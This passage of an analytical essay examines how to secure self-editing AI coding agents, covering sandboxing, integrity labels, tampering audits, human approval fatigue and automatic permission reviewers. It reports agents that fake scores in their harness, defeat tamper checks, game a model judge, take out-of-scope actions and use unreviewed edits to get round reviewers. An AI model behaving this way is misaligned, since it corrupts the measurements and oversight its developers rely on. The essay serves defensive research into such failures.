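Cohen and colleagues point out that a local program may pick up a new file within microseconds. A review at the end of the session comes too late if an editor extension has already acted on the file. To ensure that review comes first, the developer would have to give the agent a separate copy and transfer only approved changes, as YoloFS and Tether do with their staging layers. Putting the agent's work on a separate branch is not enough because, as Docker warns, the agent can still reach the entire repository.

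Reviewers may also miss files that the usual list of changes leaves out, such as version-control hooks, which Docker tells developers to inspect separately. People tire of approving things too, as Anthropic found with permission requests. Each of those requests described one action, whereas an agent session may change dozens of files.

### Running helper programs under the agent's policy

Pillar recommends running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible. A program that an editor extension starts from the workspace would then have no more access to files and the network than the agent had. This lowers I(*h*) to I(*a*) and satisfies Biba's rule without anyone having to judge the file. Hostile configuration could still run, but only with the agent's rights.

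A simple way to apply this policy is to put the editor, its extensions and the agent in one virtual machine. The developer then has fewer tools outside the machine to worry about and does not need a separate rule for each tool. But everything in the machine loses the rights that the agent lacks. For example, a version-control helper has to write to the repository's metadata, and Zed does not let any sandboxed command do that.

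Helpers that need wider rights have to stay outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares such components to an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle any request from a hostile process. Few editor extensions or local services meet that standard. Pillar therefore also recommends blocking access to privileged local services unless a task needs them, and requiring approval when an agent creates or changes anything the host runs automatically.

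A harness can apply its policy only to programs it starts or controls, so it cannot confine another company's extension or a command the developer types into an ordinary terminal. The policy also does not apply on other machines. Once the developer shares the code, a colleague's computer or a testing server may run it with entirely different rights.

Lowering the reader's level does not work for the guard. In the invented repository, the guard is a trusted program that reads what the agent writes in `shared/`. If the guard ran under the agent's policy, an agent that altered the helper would gain no extra access to files, but the guard's decisions would still be wrong. A monitor has to be more trusted than the program it restrains, so the developer must either review the helper to raise its level or give the guard a separate copy, as in a fixed core.

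### Recording who wrote each file

Provenance records track where a file came from. Cohen and colleagues want products to distinguish files the user created from those that came from the repository or the agent. Their own software also records when an unsandboxed program reads a file from the agent and whether execution follows. They argue that this would have revealed every escape in the series without needing a deny list of dangerous file names.

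Biba's audit-only policy is an early version of this idea. It gives every program and file a "corruption level", which I will write here as K(*x*) and which starts at its integrity level. When a program *p* reads a file *f*, the monitor sets

K′(*p*) = min(K(*p*), K(*f*))

and when *p* writes to *f*, it sets

K′(*f*) = min(K(*p*), K(*f*))

A file's value is therefore the lowest integrity of any information that could have influenced it. If the agent starts at a low level and writes the location helper, the helper's value falls, and the guard's value also falls when the guard loads the helper. The developer would learn about the dependency without tracing the imports first.

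However, the developer would learn this only after the guard had loaded the new code, because Biba's audit policy doesn't block anything. A monitor could use the same records to block the load, but it would then be enforcing something close to the strict policy. The records also have to cover every way data can move, because a copied file looks clean if the program that copied it didn't pass on the original's mark.

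Marks become less informative as they spread. Biba observed that when a file's integrity level can only fall, careless use eventually brings every program and file down to the lowest level. Language models make this worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so a cautious system has to give the output the marks of everything the model has read. In a repository that an agent has been rewriting for months, nearly every file may carry the same mark.

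The paper suggests that authenticated records could justify narrower labels, for example when a known maintainer has signed a change. A signature establishes who made the change, but that maintainer may have made a mistake. Someone still has to decide whether the location helper's new code is acceptable before removing its warning.

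## Can review catch what the rules miss?

Someone has to work out what the location helper's new code does before deciding whether it is acceptable. A path rule can establish that the agent changed a file in `shared/`, and a label can record that the agent wrote it, but neither can distinguish a helper that is simply faster from one that is faster because it drops an edge case. Supporters of review argue that only a reader who understands code can do that, so a person or a model has to judge what an edit does before it takes effect.

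Critics of model reviewers accept part of this argument. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* against giving a model the final decision, based on months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts. Wahi still keeps a model reviewer, because no mechanical rule can determine whether a proposed instruction teaches a general lesson or memorises a training case. Sistla and colleagues likewise left judgements about content outside Tether's scope.

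### A test made of matched pairs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* tests how well models can identify harness changes that improve an agent's results without improving its ability, or that break a condition the harness should meet, such as a limit on access.

The paper classifies each case in two ways. One is the role of the harness code where the failure occurs: execution (running a version of the agent), evaluation (scoring it), selection (choosing which versions to keep), recording (saving results and decisions) or propagation (passing versions, memory or context to later rounds). The other is the obligation that the edit breaks:

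| Obligation | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it describes |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its proper procedure |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their required contents |
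| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right source, run and version |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing |

In one example, an otherwise useful change includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the harness saves it. These lines interfere with the recording role and break its obligation to represent results faithfully (representational fidelity). The definitions of tampering ignore intent, so an honest mistake can also count.

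Real harness changes don't come with reliable labels, so the researchers planted edits in recorded changes from three systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine; AFlow, which searches for better agent workflows; and HyperAgents, which also rewrites the procedure that improves its agents. GPT 5.6 Sol inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to do the same job, but only one broke an obligation. People checked the quality of a subset.

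A path rule would have to treat both edits in a pair alike. Over a set of complete pairs, it would block the same share of tampered edits as benign ones, so it could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

### How well models find tampering

The researchers set the model two tasks. In classification (1,765 samples), it judged a marked piece of code. In localisation (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampered lines itself, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

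| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits located | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
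| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

These results support the case for review. A simple classifier that relied on the words in an edit reached only 56.2 per cent accuracy, which suggests that finding tampering takes some understanding of the code. A small Qwen model trained on similar examples located 83.4 per cent of the tampered edits but also wrongly flagged 81.2 per cent of the benign ones.

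The models were much worse at explaining what was wrong. In the classification test, Claude Opus 5 named the correct role for 47.6 per cent of the tampered edits and the correct obligation for 49.5 per cent. A developer who relied on its explanation to repair an edit would often look for the wrong fault.

### Error rates over many edits

A self-editing agent may make hundreds of edits, so a reviewer with a low error rate can still miss some tampering. Suppose a reviewer catches each tampered edit with probability *r*, and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches all of *n* tampered edits is

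*r*ⁿ

For GPT 5.6 Sol, *r* is 0.867, so the chance of catching every tampered edit is 49 per cent if there are five, 24 per cent if there are ten and 6 per cent if there are twenty.

Sol also raises false alarms. If five of the 100 edits in a run involved tampering, Sol would on average catch 4.3 of the five and wrongly flag 8.8 of the other 95, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. The proportion may be higher in practice, because the benign edits in the test resembled tampering more closely than ordinary code does.

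The independence assumption is probably false, because a reviewer that misses one tampered edit is likely to miss others like it. Wahi also found that a model judging code quality tended to be too generous. It gave four out of five to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It might likewise treat the helper's missing edge case as a welcome simplification.

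A system that searches for better scores can exploit a bias in the judge. In one of Wahi's runs, the system became no better at finding defects, but the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the system had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured.

Retries add to the problem. If an agent could submit three versions of a tampered edit and Sol's errors were independent, at least one would get through 35 per cent of the time. Wahi's system allows up to three attempts and gives the proposing model the reason each one failed. Wahi acknowledges that this can teach the model to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

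### What the audit found in released runs

The researchers then used GPT 5.6 Luna, which was much cheaper than Sol, to audit published runs of five systems. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new agents. ScientistOne, an automated research system, does not evolve its own harness, but its agents edit their workspaces and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in the final best agent |
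|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These figures count what Luna flagged, whether or not a person confirmed it. In the localisation test, Luna missed about a quarter of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the benign ones. If that false-positive rate applied to ordinary code and the errors were independent, a clean iteration with ten edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false finding. Systems that make larger changes would therefore look worse. The researchers checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, which is somewhat reassuring, but the exact percentages and the ranking deserve caution.

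The persistence results are more worrying for anyone who plans to review only the finished agent. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations, despite selection for high scores. Several of AFlow's final agents, which came from much shorter runs, had no findings. The public records for ADAS don't show which agents descended from which, so the researchers could not trace its findings.

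The types of finding also varied between systems. Evaluation code accounted for 59 per cent of the findings in HyperAgents, while execution code was the largest category in ADAS, at 42 per cent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30 per cent concerned recording. A reviewer who checked only the scoring code would miss many of these problems.

At least one case does not depend on Luna's judgement. Zhang and colleagues themselves reported that an agent in a separate Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got a perfect score by defeating a check for invented tool results, which was a failure of tamper-proofing.

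### Approval by people

A person who reviews each of an agent's edits may still miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

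The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. Still, real users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and independent researchers have also found approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 incident reports. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically.

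Approval prompts often leave out information a reviewer needs. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products are a single line with the raw command. Showing the changed code helps, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, the location helper's new code doesn't show that the guard calls it.

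Asking people to review more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that the safest policy does not send every action to a person. The result comes from simulation, not a study of people, but it is consistent with Anthropic's measurements.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this doesn't show that they review plans well, but it does suggest asking people about a few proposed versions instead of every command. YoloFS partly does this by showing staged changes, and the Infinity Machine requires human review only when a gain is unusually large.

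### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer doesn't tire, but it has other weaknesses, including that the agent can talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer with two stages. A fast filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders them. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations to keep them from swaying it.

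The two stages together blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. That is about nine of 52 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

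For self-editing agents, the bigger problem is that some actions are never reviewed. Anthropic lets most file edits inside the project go ahead without review because developers can inspect them later through version control. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that agents often used such edits to achieve the same effects as commands that the reviewer would have checked. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption in a version of Claude Code tested later that year. Mediation is therefore incomplete, and the agent in the invented repository could rewrite the location helper without review.

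A reviewer also needs to know what the agent is allowed to touch. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The requests often left out which items the agent could touch. The reviewers approved 54 per cent of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex.

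Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls. When the team added the missing rules, the reviewers' miss rates on recorded actions fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger models did not consistently help. In a further 384 runs with the rules stated from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

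This result and Anthropic's 89 per cent come from different kinds of test, so they don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands that were wrong only because they broke an unstated restriction. A weakened helper is more like the second kind. However, the benchmark was deliberately ambiguous and the added rules came from its answer key, so a developer's own rules would probably be less complete.

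Stating the rules did not remove every error. In one test, Codex's reviewer recognised that 30 medium-risk actions lacked clear authorisation, but approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it usually mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. It could easily approve an edit to one helper function on the same grounds.

### Whether a reviewer can be the monitor

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model cannot serve as the reference monitor, and calls such models "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". No formal specification states which actions the model will refuse, so nobody can verify that it enforces the intended policy. Attackers can also search for the cases it gets wrong, as Christodorescu and colleagues warned. Even if a model reviewer sees every edit and the agent cannot tamper with it, it fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism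 be verifiable.

Defenders can reply that the reviewer doesn't have to be the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself supports using models to reason about meaning while independent mechanisms enforce limits. Wahi gives a precise rule for combining them, under which a mechanical rejection overrides the model's approval, but never the reverse. Let *A* be the edits that the mechanical checks accept and *R* those that the reviewer accepts. The system applies only edits in both sets, and

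*A* ∩ *R* ⊆ *A*

The reviewer cannot admit an edit that the mechanical checks refuse, however poor its judgement. Its only possible mistakes are blocking good edits and missing bad ones that the checks allow.

Developers lose this guarantee if they loosen the mechanical checks because they have a reviewer. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

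Suppose a fixed core refuses any helper the agent wrote unless a model has approved it. The model's approval then raises the helper's integrity label, so the model is part of the trusted computing base and its error rate becomes the core's. A developer can limit the damage by also requiring tests and a person's approval, as Clark and Wilson's separation of duty suggests.

### Edits that only review can catch

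Path rules or a fixed core already handle many harmful edits, so having someone review those edits too would tire the reviewer for little benefit.

Review is needed where a good edit and a bad one use the same file, the same kind of access and similar commands, and no test or proof separates them. In a self-editing agent, such edits include:

- a new version of a shared helper, proposed for the core, that gives wrong results only in rare cases;
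- a test that still runs but no longer measures what its name suggests;
- a log or score that misstates what happened;
- a prompt that stays in its permitted file but encourages the agent to treat refusals as obstacles.

Tests can automatically catch some of the errors the rules miss. For example, once someone has noticed that the location helper misses an edge case, a sound test can reject every later version that fails to handle it. But a reviewer has to notice the omission first. To have a fair chance of doing so, the reviewer should see the old and new code together, along with a note from the dependency closure that the guard relies on this file.
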